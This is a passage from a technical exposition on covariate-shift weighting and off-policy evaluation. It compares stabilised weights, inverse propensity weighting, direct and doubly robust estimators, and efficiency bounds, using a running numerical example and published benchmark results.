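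Yamada and colleagues fitted the relative ratio by the least-squares method described earlier, taking the matrix H from a mixture of both samples. They showed that the speed of convergence depends on the ratio's largest value, so a larger α makes the ratio easier to fit. In tests with 300 draws from each of two distributions, the fit tended to improve as α went from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.95. But at α = 0.95 no weight can exceed about 1.05, and the ratio is easy to fit because it is nearly constant. Weights this uniform correct for almost none of the covariate shift.

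The table compares these choices in the example, using normalised weights throughout. The typical error is the root-mean-square error for 1,000 records, calculated from large-sample formulas.

| Weights | Share of weight on hard inputs | Estimate | Effective sample size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 0.66 | 25% of n | 0.03 |
| Capped at 3 | 43% | 0.73 | 38% of n | 0.07 |
| Power ½ | 38% | 0.75 | 42% of n | 0.09 |
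| Relative ratio, α = ½ | 36% | 0.76 | 43% of n | 0.10 |
| Power 0 | 20% | 0.82 | 50% of n | 0.16 |

Every method of stabilising the weights moves the estimate back towards 0.82, the value for the old mix of inputs. With 1,000 records, none of these methods is worth using. Raising the weights to the power ½ gives a smaller typical error than full weighting only below about 60 records, and capping them does so only below about 85. Larger shifts raise these thresholds because the full weights become noisier. The incentive to stabilise is especially strong for generated text, where each weight is a product of many ratios.

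### Choosing the power

Shimodaira noted in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that at moderate sample sizes the best weighting lies somewhere between none and full. He chose it by minimising an estimate of the expected loss on the target. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood with weights r^λ, the criterion is

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta_\lambda)\;+\;2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J_\lambda H_\lambda^{-1}\big).$$

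The sum measures how badly the fitted model predicts the recorded outcomes, and it uses the *full* weights whatever λ is. The sum is too favourable because the model was fitted to the same records, and the trace corrects for that. J is the average of r^(1+λ)ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-likelihood for one case. H is the average of r^λ times the negative of the log-likelihood's matrix of second derivatives.

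With no shift and a correct model, the trace equals the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. In the running example, a correct model with one constant parameter and equally noisy outcomes, weighted by the density ratio alone, has a trace of 1 at power 0, 1.45 at power ½ and 2 at power 1. A higher power therefore has to improve the fit to the reweighted data enough to offset the larger trace.

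The criterion needs a likelihood and a large sample. Importance-weighted cross-validation, described earlier, can choose the power for any loss. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed it partly because existing criteria did not cover classification. In a simulated two-class problem with 500 training cases, the power it chose gave an average error rate of 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for the power chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% for the best power in hindsight.

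Their recordings of brain activity suggest that moderate powers are often best. In hindsight, the best power was 0 (no weighting) for six of the 14 data sets and between 0.1 and 0.6 for the other eight, so full weighting was never best. On the one set where the procedure did worse than no weighting, it chose a power of 0.9 when 0.5 would have been best, and the error rate was 10.0% instead of 8.7%. Both criteria use the full weights to score the candidate powers, so the scores are noisy because of the same variance that flattening is meant to reduce.

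Averaging over several powers avoids relying on one noisy choice. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* fits a linear model at each of eleven powers from 0 to 1 and blends the fits, with non-negative shares that add up to 1. The shares minimise the average squared difference, over target inputs, between the blend's predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, plus a noise penalty with a multiplier of 2 or log n. The fully weighted fit stands in for the unknown truth because it has little bias in large samples. If the density ratio is bounded and the model is wrong, the blend's excess error on the target approaches that of the best possible blend. If the model is right and the multiplier grows with n, the shares correctly gather near power 0.

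A test on American birth certificates used births from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew 50 to 200 labelled births from 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled births from 2024, and estimated the ratio with KLIEP. The table shows each method's squared error beyond that of the best method in each repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

| Method | 50 births | 200 births |
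|---|---|---|
| Average over powers, multiplier log n | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| Power from weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Power from Shimodaira's criterion | 1.27 | 0.072 |
| Full weights, capped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

At every sample size, averaging did best and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Capping hardly changed the result. The differences are modest. With 50 births, the gap between averaging and full weighting is equivalent to adding a random error of about 60 grams to each prediction, and with 200 births about 20 grams.

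### Flattened scores for quasar distances

Astronomers have used flattened weights to evaluate models as well as to train them. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (Valença, Nakazono and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods for estimating a quasar's redshift from its brightness at different wavelengths. A quasar is a very bright galactic centre, and its redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, which indicates its distance. Measuring redshift directly requires a spectrum, which is expensive, so the labelled quasars are mostly the brighter ones. In one red band, the median brightness of the unlabelled candidates is about a third that of the labelled quasars, and 55% of the candidates have no measurement in that band, compared with 7% of the labelled quasars.

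The team trained a classifier to tell labelled quasars from unlabelled candidates and converted its probabilities into density ratios. With the full weights, the test set of 13,538 quasars had an effective sample size of 216, or 1.6%. They therefore also reported scores with flattened weights, raising each weight to a power of about 0.36, chosen to bring the effective sample size to 30% of the test set.

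TabPFN 2.5, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables of data, did best overall. Its loss for the predicted distribution of redshifts, where lower is better, was −2.56 without weights, −1.83 with flattened weights and −0.65 with full weights. The flattened score was thus only 38% of the way from the unweighted score to the fully weighted one. Part of the increase in loss arises because the weighted population's redshifts are harder to predict, which raises even the best attainable loss.

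The choice of weights also affects how methods compare. FlexZBoost, which is built from decision trees, scored −2.54 without weights, far ahead of a simple linear model at −0.43. With full weights it scored −0.45 against the linear model's −0.49, a difference well within the margin of error. FlexZBoost's ranges, meant to contain 90% of the true redshifts, contained 88% without weights, 84% with flattened weights and 79% with full weights. Valença and colleagues base their ranking mainly on the flattened scores and treat the fully weighted ones as a noisy check. This is defensible for a ranking, since TabPFN 2.5 was also best or tied for best on the fully weighted loss, but the flattened score does not estimate the loss to expect on the unlabelled candidates.

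The team capped even the "full" weights by limiting the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no ratio could exceed 99. If the candidates least like the labelled quasars are also the hardest, the fully weighted scores are still too favourable. A second classifier gave similar weights and the same power of 0.36. This makes a fault in one classifier less likely but doesn't test the effect of the cap.

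### Why a higher effective sample size is no evidence of accuracy

Enabe and Provasi split the error of a weighted estimate into a bias from using the wrong weights and a random error from the finite sample. The effective sample size relates only to the random error. It depends on how equal the weights are and is highest when they are all equal, whatever the target population. In the running example, the effective sample size doubles from 25% to 50% of n as the power falls from 1 to 0, while the typical error grows fivefold.

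Choosing the power to reach a fixed effective sample size makes this worse. For normal distributions with equal variance, flattened weights have an effective sample size of n × exp(−λ²d²), where λ is the power and d is the shift in standard deviations. Setting this to 30% of n gives λd = 1.1, so the power is 0.37 for a target 3 standard deviations away and 0.11 for a target 10 away. In both cases the weighted sample represents a population only 1.1 standard deviations from the source, so the estimate would be about the same for either target.

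The standard error also does not show how far flattening the weights moves the estimate. For TabPFN 2.5, it was 0.032 without weights and 0.031 with flattened weights, yet the flattened score differed from the fully weighted one by 1.18. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples around its own average, and stabilising the weights has moved that average.

Computing the estimate at several powers is more informative. In the example, powers of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 give 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.66. The estimate is still falling steadily at full weight, so any flattening leaves a bias. An estimate that stays the same across powers can still be wrong. In the earlier example, where half of the target falls on one rare input, a sample that misses this input has equal weights throughout, so every power gives the same wrong estimate.

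## Off-policy evaluation when only the policy changes

Now suppose that the inputs still come from the old population and only the policy is new. In the running example, 80% of inputs are easy, and the target policy's value on that mix is 0.82. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the policy ratio w is the only weight.

### Logged bandit data

The records for this problem are *logged bandit data*. Each contains an input x, the single action a that the logging policy chose, the probability π₀(a | x) of that choice, and the reward y that followed. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. Similarly, a website's operator sees whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether that visitor would have clicked on a different one.

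The plain average of the logged rewards, 0.71 in the example, estimates the logging policy's value instead of the target policy's. Averaging only the cases where the logged action matches the target policy's choice works if the logging policy flips a fair coin, but fails if it favours some actions. Suppose it had picked action a 90% of the time on every input. Easy cases with a would then make up 72% of the log, and hard cases with b only 2%. The average over the matching cases would be 0.89, which is too high because only 3% of them are hard.

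### Inverse propensity weighting

A *propensity* is the probability of an action given the input. *Inverse propensity weighting* multiplies each logged reward by the policy ratio w, which has the logging policy's propensity in its denominator:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(a_i,x_i)\,y_i.$$

The average runs over all n records, including those with weight zero. In the 90% case, the weights are 1/0.9 for easy inputs with a and 1/0.1 for hard inputs with b. The estimate is 0.72 × 0.9/0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.82, which is the correct value.

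This is the reweighting identity with r equal to 1, so the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right and overlap holds. It needs no model of the outcomes. Its weakness is variance. With the fair coin and binary rewards, one weighted record has variance 0.97, so 10,000 records give a standard error of 0.010, compared with 0.004 from running the target policy itself on 10,000 cases.

Having more actions to choose from makes this worse. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released records from a Japanese fashion website in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, including 1.37 million from a policy that picked at random among 80 items. For a new policy that always shows a given user one particular item, about one record in 80 has a weight of 80 and the rest have zero. The second moment of the weights is then 80, so the log is about as informative as 17,000 cases collected under the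 new policy.

### The direct method

The *direct method* replaces the missing rewards with predictions. One fits an *outcome model* f̂(a, x) to the logged inputs, actions and rewards, predicts the reward of each action the target policy might take at each recorded input, and averages:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat v(x_i),\qquad \hat v(x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat f(a,x).$$

The formula contains no weights or logged probabilities, so its variance is usually low, but its weakness is bias. Suppose the model fits one value per action, regardless of whether an input is easy or hard. From the coin's log it estimates 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for a and 0.66 for b. The direct method then gives 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.74 instead of 0.82, however large the log is. Saito and colleagues point out that the error of such a model is hard to measure from the data.

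*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025), a paper on learning new policies from logs, notes that practitioners still seem to use the direct method widely, although a well-tuned weighting method would usually do better. One reason it suggests is that the direct method may be more stable.

### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct its errors. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought it to policy evaluation from survey statistics, where Cassel, Särndal and Wretman had proposed its form in 1976. In general notation, it is

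$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat v(x_i)+w(a_i,x_i)\big(y_i-\hat f(a_i,x_i)\big)\Big].$$

To compute it:

1. Fit the outcome model on separate data.
2. At each recorded input, predict the target policy's reward, v̂(x).
3. Subtract the prediction for the logged action from the logged reward, and multiply the difference by the policy ratio.
4. Add the two numbers and average over the records.

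With the crude model above, step 2 gives 0.74 on average. Rewards on easy inputs with a exceed the prediction by 0.14, and rewards on hard inputs with b fall short by 0.16. The weighted correction is 0.4 × 2 × 0.14 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.08, which brings the estimate to 0.82.

The proof of double robustness is short. Let ŵ be the weights we actually use, which may be wrong, and let Δ = f̂ − f be the outcome model's error. At a given input, the average of one term of the estimator differs from the true value v(x) by

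$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\Delta(a,x)-\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\hat w(a,x)\,\Delta(a,x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big(1-\frac{\hat w(a,x)}{w(a,x)}\Big)\Delta(a,x).$$

The first sum is the prediction error, and the second is the average correction. The bias disappears if either the outcome model is right, which makes Δ zero, or the weights are right, which makes the bracket zero.

If both the reward model and the propensities are wrong, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is an average of the products of their errors. Suppose we use the crude model and also think the coin chose the target policy's action with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. Every weight is then 25% too large. Inverse propensity weighting would give 1.03, an impossible success rate, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.74 + 1.25 × 0.08 = 0.84. Its bias of 0.02 is 25% of the direct method's 0.08.

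However, the product of the two errors is smaller than the direct method's error only when the weights are off by less than 100%. If we believed the probability was 0.1, the weights would be five times too large and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.74 + 5 × 0.08 = 1.14, much worse than the direct method's 0.74.

### Why the variance falls

Inverse propensity weighting multiplies whole rewards by the weights. If the logging policy happens to pick the target policy's action too often, the estimate rises by an amount proportional to the reward. The doubly robust estimator applies the weights only to the outcome model's errors and the randomness in the rewards, so chance variation in the logged actions affects its estimate much less.

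The variance formula that Dudík and colleagues derived makes this precise. If the probabilities are known and the target policy always takes one particular action π(x) at each input, n times the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[v(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\sigma^2(\pi(x),x)}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}\,\Delta(\pi(x),x)^2\Big],$$

where σ² is the variance of the reward at a given input and action. Inverse propensity weighting is the special case where the model predicts zero everywhere, so that Δ² becomes the squared mean reward. In the example, the first two terms add up to 0.27 for either estimator, and only the third differs.

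| Estimator | Third term | Total | Standard error, 10,000 records | Worth in direct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.698 | 0.97 | 0.0098 | 1,500 |
| Doubly robust, crude model | 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.0054 | 5,100 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 0 | 0.27 | 0.0052 | 5,500 |

A model that ignores the difference between easy and hard inputs already provides nearly all of the gain. (Dividing by the sum of the weights has about the same effect as a model that predicts 0.82 everywhere, and gives a total of 0.30.)

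The gain from an outcome model depends on the size of the rewards. On the fashion website, fewer than 1 recommendation in 100 led to a click. At a click rate of 0.5%, the squared mean reward is only about 0.5% of the reward's variance, so even a perfect outcome model would reduce the variance of a weighted estimate by only about half a percent. A model that predicted a click rate of 10% everywhere would nearly triple the variance. Saito and colleagues note more generally that the doubly robust estimator can have a larger error than inverse propensity weighting when the outcome model is wrong.

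### The efficiency bound

No outcome model can remove the first two terms of the variance. For any target policy, they form the *efficiency bound*, the smallest asymptotic variance (n times the variance, in large samples) that a well-behaved estimator can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(a,x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid a,x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[v(x)\big].$$

"Well-behaved" here excludes estimators that do unusually well in one situation but badly in similar ones. The first part comes from random variation in the outcomes, which the weights magnify. In the example it is 0.4 × 4 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.244. The second part comes from random variation in the mix of inputs and equals 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.0256. The sum is about 0.27, which gives a standard error of about 0.005 with 10,000 records.

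The bound applies when we assume nothing about the form of the outcome model. If we knew, for example, that a and b always differed by the same amount, a direct method that used this fact could do better, but it would be biased if the assumption were false. Knowing the logging probabilities does not lower the bound because, as Kato and colleagues explain, the policy value depends only on the inputs, the target policy and the mean rewards.

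Knowing the probabilities does make the bound easier to reach. The doubly robust estimator then reaches it as long as the outcome model converges to the truth, according to Huh and Seo (2026), *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*. If the weights are estimated too, Kato and colleagues require the product of the errors in the weights and the outcome model to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is demanding. With 10,000 records, typical errors of 10% in the weights and 0.1 in the predictions could produce a bias of up to 0.01, twice the standard error.

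These results also require the model's errors on the logged cases to be representative of its errors on new cases. If the model fitted every logged reward exactly, the correction would be zero and the estimate would fall back to the direct method. *Cross-fitting* prevents this while still using all the data. One divides the log into parts, fits the model on all but one part, computes the doubly robust terms on the part left out, repeats this for every part and averages the results.

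### A policy change as a covariate shift

We can also treat the input and action as a single input. The logged pairs (x, a) then have distribution p(x)π₀(a | x), the target pairs have distribution p(x)π(a | x), and the reward given the pair has the same distribution in both. This is a covariate shift, and its density ratio is w because p(x) cancels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that this case is fairly easy because the ratio compares only the probabilities of choosing among a few actions, even when the inputs have thousands of coordinates.

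Covariate shift can also be treated as an off-policy evaluation problem. Dudík and colleagues modelled a biased sample of inputs as the result of choosing between two actions, "record this case" and "don't", with a target policy that always records. They used data on 3.9 million browser identifiers, with an average of 23.8 visits each to a web portal, and drew samples that favoured some kinds of user. Adding a linear outcome model to the weights reduced the root-mean-square error by 13.6% on average.

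The direct method involves covariate shift because it trains the outcome model on the logging policy's pairs and uses it on the target policy's. If the model is misspecified, weighting the training cases by w changes the fit. In the example, the weighted model with one value per action would estimate a's reward only from easy inputs and b's only from hard ones. The estimates would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the direct method would give exactly 0.82.

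Liu and colleagues chose *robust regression* instead, which looks for the predictions that do best against the least favourable reward distribution still consistent with the log. The solution is a normal distribution for each reward, with variance σ² given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(a,x)}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{2\rho}{w(a,x)}.$$

σ₀² is the variance of a default guess, usually centred on the middle of the possible rewards, and ρ is learned in training. If the target policy takes an action far more often than the logging policy did, w is large, the last term almost disappears, and the prediction returns to the default. Weighted training would instead rely more heavily on the few logged cases of that action. The *triply robust* estimator puts the robust predictions into the doubly robust formula. Its name refers to the more robust outcome model, but the estimator still needs either the model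 or the weights to be right.

In tests on four classification datasets, the benefit was small when the logging policy was uniform and known. On the CIFAR10 image dataset, for example, the error fell from 0.012 to 0.011. When Liu and colleagues had to estimate the logging policy, it fell from 0.070 to 0.033. On a set of handwritten digits, it fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, and an error of either size makes an estimate of an error rate useless. Each figure is for the best of several variants, chosen after the results were known, so the size of the improvements is uncertain.

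### Two comparisons on the same datasets

In the classic comparison of the three estimators, from 2011, Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets and treated each class label as an action. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset and used it as the target policy. They knew every correct label in the other half, so they could compute the classifier's true error rate there. For each case in that half, they then drew one label uniformly at random and kept only whether that label was wrong. They used each estimator to estimate the error rate from these partial records, with a linear outcome model where the estimator needed one, and repeated the draw 500 times.

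The doubly robust estimator had a smaller root-mean-square error than the direct method on all nine datasets. It beat inverse propensity weighting on seven, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. The direct method had biases of 0.06 to 0.28, but it beat inverse propensity weighting on the two smallest datasets, where the weighted estimates were very noisy. Dudík and colleagues concluded that the doubly robust estimator "virtually always improves" on inverse propensity weighting.

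In *From Weighting to Modeling*, Zhu (2026) ran a similar test on datasets from the same nine sources and got a different result. In this test, the losses contained random noise, the logging policy favoured some labels over others, and the target policy was a logistic regression classifier. The table shows root-mean-square errors for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | 2011: weighting | 2011: direct | 2011: doubly robust | 2026: weighting | 2026: direct | 2026: doubly robust |
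|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Yeast | 0.099 | 0.193 | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| Pen digits | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.051 |
| Letters | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.075 |

In Zhu's test, the doubly robust estimator was worse than inverse propensity weighting on seven of the nine datasets, likely because its outcome model was inaccurate. On the pen digits dataset, the model's predictions were off by 0.40 on average. Inverse propensity weighting implicitly predicts a loss of zero, which was probably more accurate because a good classifier's losses are mostly close to zero.

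Another of Zhu's results is hard to explain this way. On the yeast data, the average of the doubly robust estimates over thousands of simulated logs differed from the true value by 0.07. In theory, the difference should be about zero with exact probabilities and a model fitted on separate data, so the implementation may have departed from the formula. The comparison still undermines the 2011 claim of "virtually always", because the variance formula implies that a bad enough model will make the estimates worse.

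### Known and estimated probabilities

A company that runs an A/B test assigns users at random to versions of a product, so it knows the logging probabilities, as the designers of a randomised trial do. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses a log of this kind. It relies mainly on the doubly robust estimator and avoids the direct method, which would make the answer depend on a model again. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use A/B test logs to rank candidate policies before deployment, fitting the outcome models on one part of the log and ranking on another. They treat the ranking as a screening tool because the estimates are for fixed policies, while the algorithms they would deploy keep learning.

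Software that chooses at random can record the probability of each choice too, although there is not always a formula for it. One of the fashion website's two policies drew a random score for each item and showed the items with the highest scores. Saito and colleagues had to simulate this process to estimate how likely each choice had been.

A log may also combine several known policies. Suppose half of the records come from the fair coin and half from an older policy that gave the target policy's action a probability of only 0.1. Using each record's own probability gives weights of 2 and 10, with a second moment of 6. Using the average probability, 0.3, for every record instead makes every weight for the target policy's action 3.3 and lowers the second moment to 3.3. Huh and Seo note that this averaging does not always beat weighting each policy's separate estimate by its precision. They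 derive a combination with the smallest asymptotic variance in a class that contains both methods.

In other cases, such as doctors' treatment decisions, nobody recorded a probability, so we have to estimate it by predicting the logged action from the input. Using an estimated probability can give a more precise result than using the true one. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 inputs are easy and that the coin happens to pick a on 4,080 of them instead of 4,000. With the true weight of 2, these cases contribute 4,080 × 0.9 × 2/10,000 = 0.734 to the estimate, instead of the correct 0.72. With the observed frequency of 0.51, the weight is 1.96 and the contribution is 0.72, because the lower weight cancels the effect of the extra cases. If we estimate a separate probability and a separate mean reward for each kind of input and action, all three estimators give exactly the same number.

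Narita, Yasui and Yata (*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, 2018) proved a general version. Inverse propensity weighting reaches the efficiency bound if one estimates the probabilities with a flexible method that converges fast enough, but its variance is usually larger with the true probabilities. They tested this on 57,619 advertisement displays from a Japanese company that chose among four designs with known probabilities. For a policy that showed each user the design with the best predicted click rate, estimating the probabilities narrowed the confidence interval by 7% to 34%, depending on the method. The 34% reduction is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much data. They concluded that the new policy would raise the click rate by 10% to 15%, but the confidence intervals for the old and new policies still overlapped.

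The benefit of using estimated probabilities depends on having enough data to estimate them well. On Zhu's letters dataset, with 7,500 cases to estimate them from, they reduced the error of inverse propensity weighting from 0.070 to 0.030. On the glass dataset, with 80 cases, they increased it from 0.233 to 0.566, and the doubly robust estimator's error rose from 0.238 to 0.638. Errors in the probabilities that are unrelated to the sample are harmful even in large logs. When Zhu multiplied the true probabilities on the letters dataset by random noise, the error of inverse propensity weighting rose from 0.070 to 0.319. The doubly robust estimator's error rose from 0.075 to 0.337 because its linear outcome model was too inaccurate to make up for the wrong weights.

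## Off-policy evaluation when the population changes too

When the policy and the mix of inputs both change, we want the target policy's value on the target population, which is 0.66 in the running example. We have a log of n cases from the source population, each with an input x, an action a and a reward y, and a sample of m inputs from the target population, x′₁ to x′ₘ, without actions or rewards. For example, a hospital considering a treatment rule from a trial elsewhere has its own patients' ages and histories but hasn't yet treated anyone under the rule.

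Multiplying the logged rewards by the combined weight gives the right answer on average, but the result is noisy and depends entirely on the fitted density ratio. Kato and colleagues therefore extended the doubly robust estimator to this setting. (The conference version of Kato and colleagues' paper lists Uehara first, and later papers cite it under that name.)

### Predictions for the new inputs, corrections from the old log

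Their estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \hat v(x'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat r(x_i)\,\hat w(a_i,x_i)\big(y_i-\hat f(a_i,x_i)\big),$$

where f̂ is the outcome model and v̂(x) is its prediction of the target policy's reward at x, as before.

The first sum is the direct method applied to the new population. It needs no weights because its inputs already come from that population. The second sum estimates the average error of the direct method's reward predictions. Only the log contains rewards, so these errors must be computed on logged cases, and the combined weight makes those cases represent the target population under the target policy.

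The crude outcome model from the previous section predicts 0.76 for action a and 0.66 for action b on every input. Its average prediction for the target policy over the target inputs is 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.70. In the log, easy cases with a make up 40% of records and have a combined weight of 1, and their outcomes exceed the prediction by 0.14. Hard cases with b make up 10% and have a combined weight of 6, and their outcomes fall short by 0.16. The correction is 0.4 × 1 × 0.14 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.16 = −0.04, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66.

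The earlier proof of double robustness carries over, with the combined weight in place of the policy ratio. If Δ is the outcome model's error, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\Big(1-\frac{\hat r(x)\,\hat w(a,x)}{r(x)\,w(a,x)}\Big)\Delta(a,x)\Big].$$

The bias of the doubly robust estimator vanishes if either the outcome model or the product of the density ratio and the policy ratio is correct. The individual ratios can be wrong as long as their errors cancel, as they would if the density ratio were a third too low and the policy ratio 50% too high.

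### The ordinary doubly robust estimator loses its protection

Kato and colleagues warn that the ordinary doubly robust estimator is no longer doubly robust when the inputs shift. Even with a perfect outcome model and a perfect policy ratio, the estimator computed from the logged data alone converges to 0.82, the target policy's value on the old inputs.

One repair is to average the predictions over the target inputs but still weight the correction by w alone. This works if the outcome model is right, because the correction is then zero, but it can make the estimate worse if the model is wrong. With the crude model it gives 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78, which is further from 0.66 than the uncorrected 0.70. The model predicts too little on the old mix of inputs (0.74 instead of 0.82) and too much on the new one (0.70 instead of 0.66), so a correction for the old mix raises an estimate that is already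 too high.

### Knowing the logging policy is no longer enough

In a randomised experiment without a shift, the experimenters know w exactly, so the doubly robust estimate converges to the right value even if the outcome model is wrong. With a shift, they still know w but have to estimate r, so convergence to the right value is guaranteed only if either the estimate of r or the outcome model is correct.

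Suppose we know that the coin was fair but use the penalised least-squares density ratios from the section on ratio fitting, 0.44 for easy inputs and 2 for hard ones, instead of 0.5 and 3. The estimates of the true value, 0.66, are then:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct method, crude model | 0.70 |
| Weighting | 0.52 |
| Weighting, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.69 |
| Doubly robust, crude model | 0.69 |

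The doubly robust estimate is biased by only 0.026, even though the weight on the hard inputs is a third too low. Pure weighting is off by 0.14 because it applies the same weighting error to whole rewards instead of to prediction errors. Normalising the weights removes most of the gap between the two in this case.

The two fitted functions also tend to have large errors on the same inputs. Where an input is much rarer in the log than in the target, the density ratio is large and hard to estimate, and the outcome model has few cases to learn from. The second model therefore offers the least protection where the population has changed most.

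### Cross-fitting and the rate condition

Kato and colleagues use cross-fitting, as in the previous section, but the density ratio depends on both samples, so both have to be split:

1. Divide the log and the target inputs at random into k parts each.
2. Set aside one part of each. On the remaining data, fit the outcome model, the policy ratio (unless it is known) and the density ratio.
3. Average the model's predictions over the target inputs set aside, and add the average weighted error over the logged cases set aside.
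4. Repeat for each pair of parts and average the k results.

They then proved that errors in the fitted functions do not affect the estimate in large samples if the combined weight meets the product condition from the previous section. The typical error of the combined weight, multiplied by that of the outcome model, must shrink faster than 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, for example, the standard error falls by a factor of 10, so this product must fall by more than that. It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), which in this example means by a little more than a factor of 3.2. One error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to make up for it.

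Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, state the condition separately for the two parts of the weight. Two products must shrink fast enough: the outcome model's error times the error in the logging probabilities, and the outcome model's error times the error in the classifier that separates source from target. In a randomised trial the first product is zero, so only the second has to shrink.

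Liu and colleagues consider this requirement easy to satisfy with flexible machine learning, but the theory of unbounded density ratios described earlier suggests it can be harder. In the least smooth case that theory covers, the ratio's error shrinks only at about n^(−1/4), so the outcome model would have to converge faster than that.

The condition is still much weaker than what weighting alone requires. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), which concerns training predictors, notes that the usual weighted fit performs poorly unless the estimated density ratio converges at nearly the 1/√n rate of a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters. One referee of Kato and colleagues' paper remarked that many researchers consider the "one model must be right" property a distraction and care more about the convergence rates. That view is reasonable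 because both models are usually somewhat wrong in practice, and the product condition describes that case.

### The efficiency bound

Under these conditions the estimator reaches the efficiency bound for the new problem. In terms of the two sample sizes, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_0}\big[r(x)^2\,w(a,x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid a,x)\big]+\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}_q\big[v(x)\big].$$

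Setting r to 1 and m to n gives the bound from the previous section. The two terms mean the same as they did there, except that the random mix of inputs is now that of the target sample.

In the example, easy cases with a contribute 0.4 × 1² × 0.09 = 0.036 to the first term, and hard cases with b contribute 0.1 × 6² × 0.25 = 0.9. The target policy's mean reward is 0.9 on easy inputs and 0.5 on hard ones, so the second term's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.038. With 10,000 logged cases and 10,000 target inputs, the variance is (0.936 + 0.038)/10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0052 without the change in population. Nearly all of the increase comes from the hard cases with b, which account for 92% of the variance.

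We can also use the formula to decide which kind of data to collect. Unlimited target inputs would only lower the standard error from 0.0099 to 0.0097, whereas doubling the log would lower it to 0.0071. Another referee suggested that the best split between the two samples follows a ratio of standard deviations. If both kinds of record cost the same, this ratio in the example is √0.936/√0.038, or about five logged cases for every target input. However, target inputs are usually cheaper, and having more of them also improves the fitted density ratio, an effect the formula leaves out.

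*Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues, 2023) estimates the standard error from real data as the square root of the sum of two terms. The first is the sample variance of the predictions on target inputs, divided by m. The second is the average squared weighted prediction error in the log, divided by n. The paper caps very large weights in this calculation, but not in the estimate itself. This standard error measures only random error, so it would not reveal the bias of 0.026 in the example above.

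### Why estimated probabilities can beat the true ones

Weighted estimates can be more precise with estimated logging probabilities than with the true ones, as the previous section described. Kato and colleagues found the same under covariate shift. They compared two weighting estimators that both used an estimated density ratio. The one that also estimated the logging probabilities reached the efficiency bound, while the one that used the true probabilities had a larger asymptotic variance.

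The table shows the size of the effect in the running example, again with 10,000 logged cases and 10,000 target inputs. "Counted" means we estimate a ratio from the frequencies in the samples.

| Estimator | Standard error | Worth in direct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, both ratios known | 0.0131 | 1,300 |
| Weighting, r counted and w known | 0.0126 | 1,400 |
| Weighting, both known, divided by the sum of the weights | 0.0103 | 2,100 |
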